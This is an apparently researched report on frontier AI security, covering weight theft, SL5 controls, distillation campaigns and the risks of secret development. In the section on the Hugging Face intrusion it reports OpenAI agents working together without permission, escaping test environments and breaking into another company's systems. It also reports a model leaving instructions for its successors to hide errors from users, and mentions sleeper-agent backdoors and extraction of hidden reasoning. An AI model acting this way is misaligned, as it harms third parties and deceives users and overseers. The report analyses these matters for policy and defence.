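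Anthropic also accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source code files, containing more than 500,000 lines, for about three hours, according to *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, an article on the investor website Value the Markets. At OpenAI, a menu in its Codex programming tool briefly let some customers use unreleased models, including GPT-5.5. Both were company mistakes that took little skill to exploit. Developers can also cause breaches. DW reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

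None of these accounts describes a stolen weight file, so the finding of December 2025 still holds as far as the public record goes. But companies do not always disclose intrusions. OpenAI told its employees and board about the 2023 intrusion into a staff discussion forum but did not tell the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The company reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no ties to a government. Aschenbrenner, who then worked there, objected that a state such as China could have got in just as easily.

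In July 2026 the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED noted that no rule then in force required AI developers to disclose such failures publicly. Some victims may not know they have anything to disclose. RAND found that most intrusions by the most capable groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore some reassurance about criminals, who tend to sell or post what they steal, but very little about states.

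### What the highest level would require

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, produced a first draft of requirements for the top level, SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though being named in the acknowledgements does not imply that they endorse the whole draft.

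The draft contains 43 controls, or security requirements, and covers only those that take years to prepare. A complete SL5 system would need many more. The draft adapts its controls from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue that many high-security organisations already use. NIST is developing its own set of controls for advanced AI from the same catalogue.

The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the most sensitive models sit in "weight enclaves", which are more tightly isolated still:

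- Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that a thief could not extract the weights in a useful time even if no one noticed the attempt.
- Only tested and digitally signed software can run there, and researchers cannot write and run code interactively.
- Each enclave occupies a single building, and staff must carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted storage devices.
- Only people with the highest clearance may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

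AI-written experiments can run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments, which preserves some of the freedom that research needs. But no part of the network is publicly accessible, so a developer could not sell ordinary hosted access to a model kept there. SL5 would therefore limit that model to internal use, the most closed rung of the access ladder. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and whose best model would be worth more for internal work than for sale.

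Work on buildings, chips and staff vetting needs to start earliest. A secure area needs continuous walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against stray electromagnetic signals, and entrances with interlocking doors. Manufacturers must include the necessary security features in chips before they finalise a design. Thiergart and colleagues cite NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, whose memory protection still depends on the computer's main processor. A laboratory that asks for changes once the chips are on sale is years too late. Vetting takes time because the company has to build something close to a government clearance programme without a government's powers.

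The plan depends partly on reliably detecting training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned, which no one can yet do. Encryption also may not be able to protect a long-distance link between buildings from a leading state, in which case training one model across several sites may become impractical. A developer's own security chief would certify its secure areas, and the plan leaves open whether that offers as much assurance as government accreditation.

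Thiergart and colleagues think a laboratory with automated AI researchers would need SL5, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of such researchers by 2028. If that forecast and the one for SL5 are both right, SL5 could arrive a year after the systems it is supposed to protect.

### Where one failure is enough

Spare copies of the weights are the simplest technical single point of failure. An attacker who finds a forgotten copy on a less secure server can bypass every defence around the main one, and RAND gives this as an example of how a theft can succeed despite otherwise comprehensive security. The remedy is to keep the weights on a few monitored systems and track every copy. Taken too far, restricting access can lock out the developer itself. At SL5, RAND would also rule out any back-up way to recover encryption keys. A thief could abuse such a back-up, but without one, a developer that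 lost its only key would lose its own model.

Administrators pose a risk because they can grant access, change settings and sometimes erase the evidence. A thief who takes over an administrator's account gains those powers without corrupting anyone. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than the low tens, while others thought that limit unnecessary or impossible. The disagreement matters less if staff can use a model without being able to copy it. A developer can also require two people to approve any sensitive operation, as Thiergart and colleagues propose.

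Defences that share a supplier can all fail at once. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each independent layer of security, the two layers required at SL3 would let through 25% of attempts, the four at SL4 about 6%, and the eight at SL5 about 0.4%. But if all eight layers use equipment from one supplier, and there is a 5% chance that the attacker has secretly compromised it, the attacker's chance of success rises to more than 5%. Adding a ninth layer from the same supplier would barely change that.

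Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between buildings. Advanced AI chips offer far less choice of manufacturer, and an attacker who altered one during manufacture could bypass every protection built on it. A shared supplier can also expose several laboratories at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered attacks through software suppliers feasible for every class of attacker, partly because most AI development relies on the same open-source components.

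A single trusted insider is the hardest of these weaknesses to remove. Two-person rules work well for weights, since a second person can refuse to approve a transfer, but they do much less for ideas, which an employee can remember from a meeting and repeat. Dividing the research into compartments reduces what most employees can reveal, but someone still has to combine the parts into a working model, and that person becomes a more attractive target as everyone else learns less.

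### What secrecy costs and what partial security buys

Critics argue, with good evidence, that state-proof security is unattainable. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. An AI company with open offices and a young security team will probably not do better than the National Security Agency, which could not keep all its secrets.

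But security can help a developer even if a state could still break it. To break into a laboratory at SL4, a state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations, which it also wants for other targets. Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's 2024 study, takes this approach in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a US programme that would stop the overwhelming majority of attackers and keep open the option of stopping the most capable states. The Institute for Progress, which published the proposal, says each recommended step would improve security even without the others.

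However, partial security makes theft hardest when the defences are about equally strong, because an attacker will look for the easiest route. An expensive improvement to one defence may achieve little if another remains weak. For example, shielding a data centre against electronic eavesdropping does not stop a thief who can use a former contractor's password.

Delaying theft also helps, particularly for weights, because a model that takes two years to extract may be obsolete by the time the copy is complete. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some ideas keep their advantage for only weeks before rivals discover them independently, while others stay valuable for years. A developer gains little by imposing severe restrictions to protect an idea that its competitors will soon have anyway.

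The other main objection is that secrecy would cripple research. At the fourth level for ideas, employees may have to accept limits on foreign travel, report personal relationships and submit social media posts for review. At the fifth, they could not work remotely on the protected research and might live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think security probably conflicts more with productivity for ideas than for weights, since so much of a laboratory's daily work involves ideas. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical protections essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these protections were worth the money.

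How much a developer should let security slow its research depends on how much it would otherwise expect to lose to theft. Suppose it has a nine-month lead that a theft would wipe out. Stricter security cuts the chance of theft over the next year from 40% to 20%, which saves 1.8 months of lead on average. If the security slows research by 10%, the developer loses 1.2 months of progress over the year, which is less than it saves. If the slowdown is 20%, it loses 2.4 months and would keep more of its lead, on average, by accepting the higher risk of theft.

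These figures are illustrative, and the experts RAND interviewed differed widely about the real costs. The calculation also counts only the developer's lead. A government worried that a stolen model would help someone make a weapon might accept a much greater slowdown.

Rules about nationality could be especially damaging, because American laboratories depend heavily on researchers born abroad. Thiergart and colleagues propose a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, but companies could check the answers only against sources they can lawfully consult. They do not resolve how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. A developer that excluded everyone it could not fully check would lose capable researchers who posed no threat.

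The order that suspended Anthropic's two models in June 2026 showed how disruptive a rule based on nationality can be. Citizenship is also a crude guide to risk. The accidental xAI leak of 2025, for example, came from a US government employee.

Restrictions can also cause leaks by driving researchers to freer workplaces, taking years of knowledge with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified former employees as one of six new risks. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk but can't remove it, because former employees still remember how the models work.

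The SL5 Task Force proposes to limit costs by preparing early and imposing the strictest rules only when necessary. A laboratory could build secure facilities and order better chips now while most of its researchers carried on as before. This would avoid years of disruption, but someone would have to recognise the danger at least six months before it arrived. Imposing SL5 at that point would also not recover ideas that had already leaked.

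## How much can be copied through ordinary paid access?

Isolated networks and two-person rules protect what a developer keeps in its own buildings, but not the answers it sells. Rivals can train their own models on those answers, a process called distillation, so a closed developer gives away some of its model's ability through ordinary sales. How much depends on what the answers contain and who can buy them.

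### What a rival can learn from answers

Distillation starts with a set of tasks, say 100,000 programming problems. The rival sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to predict each answer one token at a time. If the student gave a 10% chance to the token that the teacher chose, training adjusts the student's weights to raise that chance. After enough examples, the student also handles new problems more like the teacher would.

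A rival can also use the teacher model as a grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade answers against a scoring guide. DeepSeek could then use the grades as rewards when training its own model.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale copying without permission, which is the company's definition rather than a legal one. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that "theft" is the wrong word for distilling a closed model. Copyright may protect a model's software, but the distiller never sees it.

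Skills that are visible in a model's answers transfer well. Anthropic lists coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and the use of software tools. In its own research, it found that a rival could make large gains with fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers barely touched on those subjects, because better reasoning helps with almost everything. Anthropic is describing the copying of its own product, so these findings need outside replication.

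Safeguards transfer poorly to copied models. Some are filters that run outside the model, and a rival looking for useful answers has little reason to collect refusals. Anthropic says the protections on Claude do not carry over to models distilled from it.

Distillation also gives a rival much less than the weights would. A thief with the weights can run the model immediately, but a distiller needs its own capable model, chips and engineers, and ends up with only an approximation. It also has to query the original model again to copy each improvement. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

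The most valuable output is often the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because another model can be trained on it to learn how to reach the answer. Developers therefore hide much of this reasoning from customers, and rivals try to recover it.

### What the developers have disclosed

OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025. Just Security, a website on law and national security, reports that OpenAI later told the US House of Representatives' committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. The detailed figures date from 2026, when Anthropic published two sets and included another in a letter to a Senate committee, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has described. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on 30 September.

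| Disclosure | Accused | Scale claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic's Senate letter, June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million exchanges, about 25,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July |
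| OpenAI, September 2026 | People working for Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days, from all suspects |

All of these are the developers' own claims. Anthropic supported its February attributions with some evidence, including internet addresses, details attached to requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Outsiders cannot check that data. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to provide any, citing security. OpenAI also did not know whether all the activity was connected.

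The operators in the OpenAI campaign tried to get the company's models to reproduce hidden reasoning. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or enter its databases. OpenAI said the attempts were not necessarily successful and gave no success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Independent researchers had recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but could no longer do so after the companies responded. Their work is good evidence that the weakness was real, but it does not identify who exploited it.

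Some of the alleged copying went beyond sending prepared questions. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers to those customers as coming from Moonshot's own model, Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. This would have given Moonshot realistic tasks as well as answers, but it would also have exposed the customers' secrets to an American company. Anthropic believes one of those customers, who uploaded surveillance records from Chengdu, probably had ties to the Chinese military.

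Alibaba allegedly also used Claude as a research assistant to help build the systems in which it trains its own models. A customer who does this gains from paid access without distilling anything.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reported that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weight file) and was the first open model to top a public ranking for programming web pages.

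Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot on 22 July of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable 5. The White House separately alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into suspected Chinese theft of intellectual property, which could lead to sanctions.

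Moonshot had already denied the charge. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who heads its enterprise business, said that K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model and owed its gains to a new architecture. He described a training method that he said got as much from 20 trillion tokens of data as other methods would from 40 trillion. These are a company's claims about its own product, and even if they are true, some of K3's training data could have come from Claude, since a model with an original design can still be trained on another model's answers.

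Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his reply and researchers' objections that officials had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

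Xian's argument is good against the idea that Moonshot built K3 entirely from Fable's answers, but weaker against the narrower charge that Moonshot used some distilled answers. Some customers had used Fable before the suspension of 12 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. A developer can also add distilled answers late in training, which takes far less time than training a model from scratch. Moonshot could also have used older models, and Anthropic says that most of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Anthropic's Opus models.

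Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked K3 for undercutting the income of frontier developers but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance, 李 reported. Ball's view carries some weight because he works for a competitor with every reason to play down Moonshot's achievement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

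It is still unsettled how much of Chinese developers' progress came from distillation. Anthropic argued in February that their rapid advances depended "in significant part" on American models. It made this claim while defending chip export controls, which would look ineffective if Chinese companies had caught up without that help.

If Moonshot's 23 million alleged exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 23 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 20 trillion in Huang's example. That is too little to replace the broad training that gives a model its general knowledge, but it could still matter a great deal in the later stages, where developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples to teach reasoning and programming.

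A proper estimate of how much the copied answers helped would require training the same model with and without them and comparing the results. Only the accused companies have the models and data to do that for their own products. The disclosures are therefore stronger evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale than that those answers made K3 a frontier model.

### Buying through a subsidiary

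A Chinese company may not need false accounts. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they had supplied AI services to Singapore-based units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (also reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, though Alibaba is challenging its listing in court.

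The sales were legal because the list restricts what the US Defense Department itself may buy, and export controls did not cover the Singaporean units' use of these AI services. Whether to sell was therefore largely up to the sellers, who have set different limits.

| Provider | Hong Kong | Chinese-owned units in Singapore | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Allowed | Allowed | Usage policies forbid distillation |
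| OpenAI | Restricted | Some allowed | Only where it can enforce safeguards and monitor use |
| Anthropic | Restricted | **Refused** | The ban follows ownership |

The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* quotes OpenAI's defense of its approach, "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". OpenAI had suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in June because it suspected distillation. One advantage of selling to customers under their own names, as the suspension shows, is that the seller knows whose access to cut off.

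Anthropic has the strictest rule and has reported the largest campaigns. It may look harder for them or publish more than its competitors, so this does not prove that the rule fails. But a ban does not remove the demand. Anthropic says the companies it refused went to proxy services, which resell access through accounts opened with false identities and stolen payment cards. Most of the 5,380 accounts in the ten-day Moonshot case appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

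Screening customers by country fails because a company's address reveals little about who controls it. Suppose a company in China owns 60% of a holding company elsewhere, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The parent controls both, but its economic share of the Singaporean firm is only 36% (60% of 60%). The firm would pass a check based on addresses, and it would also pass one that counts only economic shares of at least half. If the firm then buys through a reseller in Japan, the developer may see only a Japanese customer.

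The Atlantic Council found the same pattern in its study of the market for spyware, software that secretly monitors someone's phone or computer. Sellers set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around export restrictions. QuaDream, an Israeli seller, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European buyers. A company can register a new subsidiary faster than a government can add it to a list of restricted firms. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends making resellers and business customers disclose their real owners, and tracking the people who run restricted firms when they reappear under a new company name.

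### The customer check

The single point of failure for a developer that sells hosted access is the decision to accept a customer. If the developer mistakenly accepts a rival, its servers will send that rival the model's answers. The weights stay safe and the developer can close the account, but it cannot recover the answers it has already sent.

Even a very good check on new accounts may not prevent large-scale copying. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. If proxy operators tried to open 100,000 accounts and the developer rejected 99% of them, the remaining 1,000, used at the same rate, could collect 16 million exchanges, about the total in Anthropic's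 February disclosure, in under three weeks.

Monitoring customers after they join provides some backup. OpenAI says it saw the first suspicious activity on 1 July and had fully disrupted the campaign by 28 July. But copiers can divide their prompts among thousands of accounts, so a developer has to spot the pattern across them. The 16,000 prompts that OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July averaged about four per user, too few for any ordinary limit on individual use to stop.

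Some copying also bypasses the check. Proxy operators use access keys stolen from legitimate companies that have already passed it. They also save and sell their customers' exchanges with a model, so a rival can buy the model's answers without contacting the developer.

Tighter checks would mostly affect honest users, because there are so many more of them. If 10,000 of a million applicants were fraudulent, a developer that caught 95% of the frauds and wrongly rejected 2% of everyone else would stop 9,500 frauds and turn away 19,800 honest applicants. Honest applicants with the least paperwork would probably be turned away most often. Anthropic has already tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often.

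Measures against copying also create problems for customers who aren't copying. Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for programmers to find out why the model made a mistake. Looking for patterns across accounts requires monitoring everyone's use of the service, including that of companies with confidential work. A ban based on ownership excludes Chinese-owned firms that have copied nothing.

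Restricting access to frontier models can also hurt security researchers. One told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*) that he uses these models to track AI's progress in persuasion and in finding software flaws. He worried that as Chinese models improve, restrictions on the best American ones would leave defenders with fewer ways to see what is coming.

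## What can go wrong inside a closed project if nothing is stolen?

A model that never leaves its developer's servers could still cause serious harm. It might have a dangerous flaw, an insider might tamper with it, or the people in charge might use it to gain power over everyone else. Secrecy makes these problems harder to catch because fewer people can see what is going on.

Some secrecy is routine because companies test new models for months before releasing them. AI Frontiers points out that policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers of models that stay internal. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months.

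### The case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would become far more dangerous with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and thinks there is a good chance that someone will train it before the end of the decade. His argument runs as follows:

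1. Companies already keep new abilities to themselves for a while. Kokotajlo guesses that three to nine months usually pass between a frontier ability first existing and the public hearing of it.
2. The leaders of an AGI project would stay quiet for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. Meanwhile, they would use the system to automate their research and build stronger ones.
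3. Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group, made up of company leaders and selected officials, would decide which warnings to take seriously.
4. Some flaws lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Hurried, largely automated development would probably produce a few such flaws, and one could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its overseers.
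5. The likeliest result is a superhuman system that its makers wrongly trust. If they turn out to be right to trust it, a tiny group has unprecedented power.

Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House even if its leaders have bad motives. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already supported it would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also lack the expertise to judge the system's safety, and would hesitate to consult many outside experts because any of them could leak the secret.

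Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make matters worse by setting off a race. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China would discover a secret project even if the American public did not. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He wants developers to publish their best internal test results and a safety case (a written argument that the system is safe enough), but not the weights. He also wants them to let employees criticise the safety case in public, and he would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models that a company uses internally.

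Kokotajlo estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into finding problems, but extra reviewers help only with flaws that someone could find. If each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is about 45% with 30 reviewers and over 99% with 300. But if there is a 40% chance that no existing method could reveal the flaw, no number of reviewers can raise the chance of finding it above 60%. Openness would therefore help least with the flaws that worry Kokotajlo most, those that a system conceals.

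It is hard to say how common such flaws would be. AI Frontiers cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers created "sleeper agent" models that passed every safety test but misbehaved under specific conditions. The researchers built the flaw in deliberately, so the experiment is good evidence that tests can miss such a flaw, but not that training often produces one by accident. Kokotajlo's estimates of how an AGI might turn out deserve little weight, since they add up to only 95% and include two categories that he doesn't define.

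Wider access also weakens security. Alibaba's alleged copying of Claude needed only about 3,500 accounts at its peak, so a developer that admitted 10,000 researchers would have to check them far better than it checks ordinary customers. Kokotajlo acknowledges that even if those researchers found a serious problem, the company's leaders would still decide what to do about it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

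In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems during an internal OpenAI test. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had been working together without permission and that about 700 had joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

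An internal failure at OpenAI harmed Hugging Face without anyone stealing a model. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI first detected suspicious activity on 19 July, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that by then Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the break-in without knowing who was responsible.

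The delay supports Kokotajlo's worry that a developer can miss what its own systems are doing. It is weaker evidence that the cause was too few observers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's teams had seen agents behaving unexpectedly and getting out of their test environments as early as May. More observers might have taken those signs more seriously, or might have been equally slow to act. A developer that planned to publish its weights could have had the same accident before release.

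The outside review also had limits. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but their agreement with the company excluded from the review the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. If they had split these up and read for eight hours a day, each would have needed to read about eight items a minute, before opening any of the 1,300 longer records of the agents' work.

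The reviewers relied heavily on AI to do the reading, including an agent that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the reviewers, told Axios that they did not think this agent had deceived them but could not confirm that it hadn't. Outsiders may therefore depend on a developer's AI systems for the facts almost as much as the developer does.

California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 cases that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That figure is an allegation that no court has tested yet.

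### Tampering that passes into later models

Developers use their current models to write code, produce training data and grade new models' answers. An insider who tampers with one model can therefore affect the next one without touching it. For example, an engineer might secretly alter a model so that it overlooks one executive's misconduct. If the company uses that model to grade its successor, the grading may reward the successor for overlooking the same misconduct, and deleting the first model would not undo that training.

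If the company's checks had an independent 50% chance of catching the bias in each generation, the bias would survive three generations one time in eight. It would be more likely to survive if the company also used the altered model to run the checks. Two-person rules make it harder to alter a model secretly, but they don't help if both people are part of the plan or the second doesn't understand the change.

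A model may also influence its successors without an insider's help. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users. OpenAI found and published this, so an internal check worked in that case. There is less public evidence of deliberate tampering, and most of it comes from experiments.

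### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines proposals to merge Western AGI development into a single project. A merger would reduce the number of organisations that need protection, but also leave fewer outsiders able to recognise tampering or abuse.

| Issue | Likely effect of one project | What could change the result |
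|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | Less racing | Teams inside one project may still compete, and regulation could restrain several projects |
| Racing between the US and China | Unclear | Pooled computing power could extend the US lead, but China might merge its projects too |
| Concentration of power | **More** | Rules could require the project to sell access and accept oversight |
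| Security | Unclear | The project would have more resources but might attract stronger attacks |

A longer American lead could reduce racing by giving the United States time to slow down when AI became most dangerous. If pooling computing power extended a six-month lead to nine months, the project could pause for three months and keep its original lead. But bureaucracy and less innovation could cancel the gain, and a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies examine one another's products and publish safety research to look more responsible.

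The effect on power is clearer. Staff at competing companies have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and a merger would leave no competitors to do this. Without competitors, the project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. Forethought also expects the project to become closer to the US government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to several.

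A closed project would make it easier for a small group to seize control. Its leaders could secretly train a model to serve them, and few outsiders would know enough to detect it. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to initial training and safety tests, while private companies adapt and sell models nearly as capable as the project's best. But they have seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules. A company with competitors at least has to offer access to its models to stay in business.

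#### Security in a merged project

A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, but attackers might not have fewer ways in, some of which depend on the number of employees and buildings. Suppose three projects employ 1,000 people each, while a merged project with government money grows to 5,000. If each employee has a 0.01% chance of passing secrets to a foreign state in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 26% across the three projects and 39% in the merged one.

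Merging could also provoke larger attacks. Foreign governments would learn where the best model was and how much the United States valued it, and one theft could capture the work of the whole West. A state that had been dividing its best operations among three companies could direct them all at one project.

Those attacks could also come earlier. A rival that expected the project to become more secure would have reason to attack before the new defences were ready, and the strictest defences (SL5) take years to prepare. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a merger is more likely to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive.

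They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stress that they could easily be wrong. They also think that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are.

The main reply is that several projects are only as secure as the least secure of them, a problem that allies who share a model also face. This reply is strongest when the projects have almost equally capable models, since a thief could steal from the least secure one and still get one of the best models. A thief would gain much less if that project were a year behind. Hadshar and Davidson answer that the US government could provide strong security for every project or require it, but they say they are not security experts.

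Their conclusion also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that does not share human aims below 10%, and acknowledge that many people put it higher. Someone who thinks the chance is higher and that a single project would be more careful could reasonably accept more concentrated power in return.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

A company can let outsiders examine its models without giving them the weights. Evaluators have traditionally tested a model shortly before its public release, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch failures during training or internal use. The Hugging Face intrusion was one such failure. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company, where they could also check how well it monitors its models.

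Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give such evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. The next month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments.

Anthropic also named the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies already have a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory they have other significant business with. Accenture may still do the work well, but it could lose a valuable partner if it writes a critical report.

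OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
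| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms give evaluators less access than an employee would normally have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators may ask to speak to more people, and that the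 company expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects more broadly that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate.

The publication terms are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems fair, though the programme's value will depend on reports the evaluators have yet to write.

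### Whistleblowers, governments and shared findings

Employees see more than any visiting evaluator, but they can lose their jobs for talking about it. Within weeks of Altman's promise, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

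Outsiders can't tell from the public record who is right. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported the three researchers' claim that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The dismissals could have that effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. A company can also use the rules that protect research ideas from spies to justify punishing a whistleblower, and dividing research into compartments leaves each employee with less to report.

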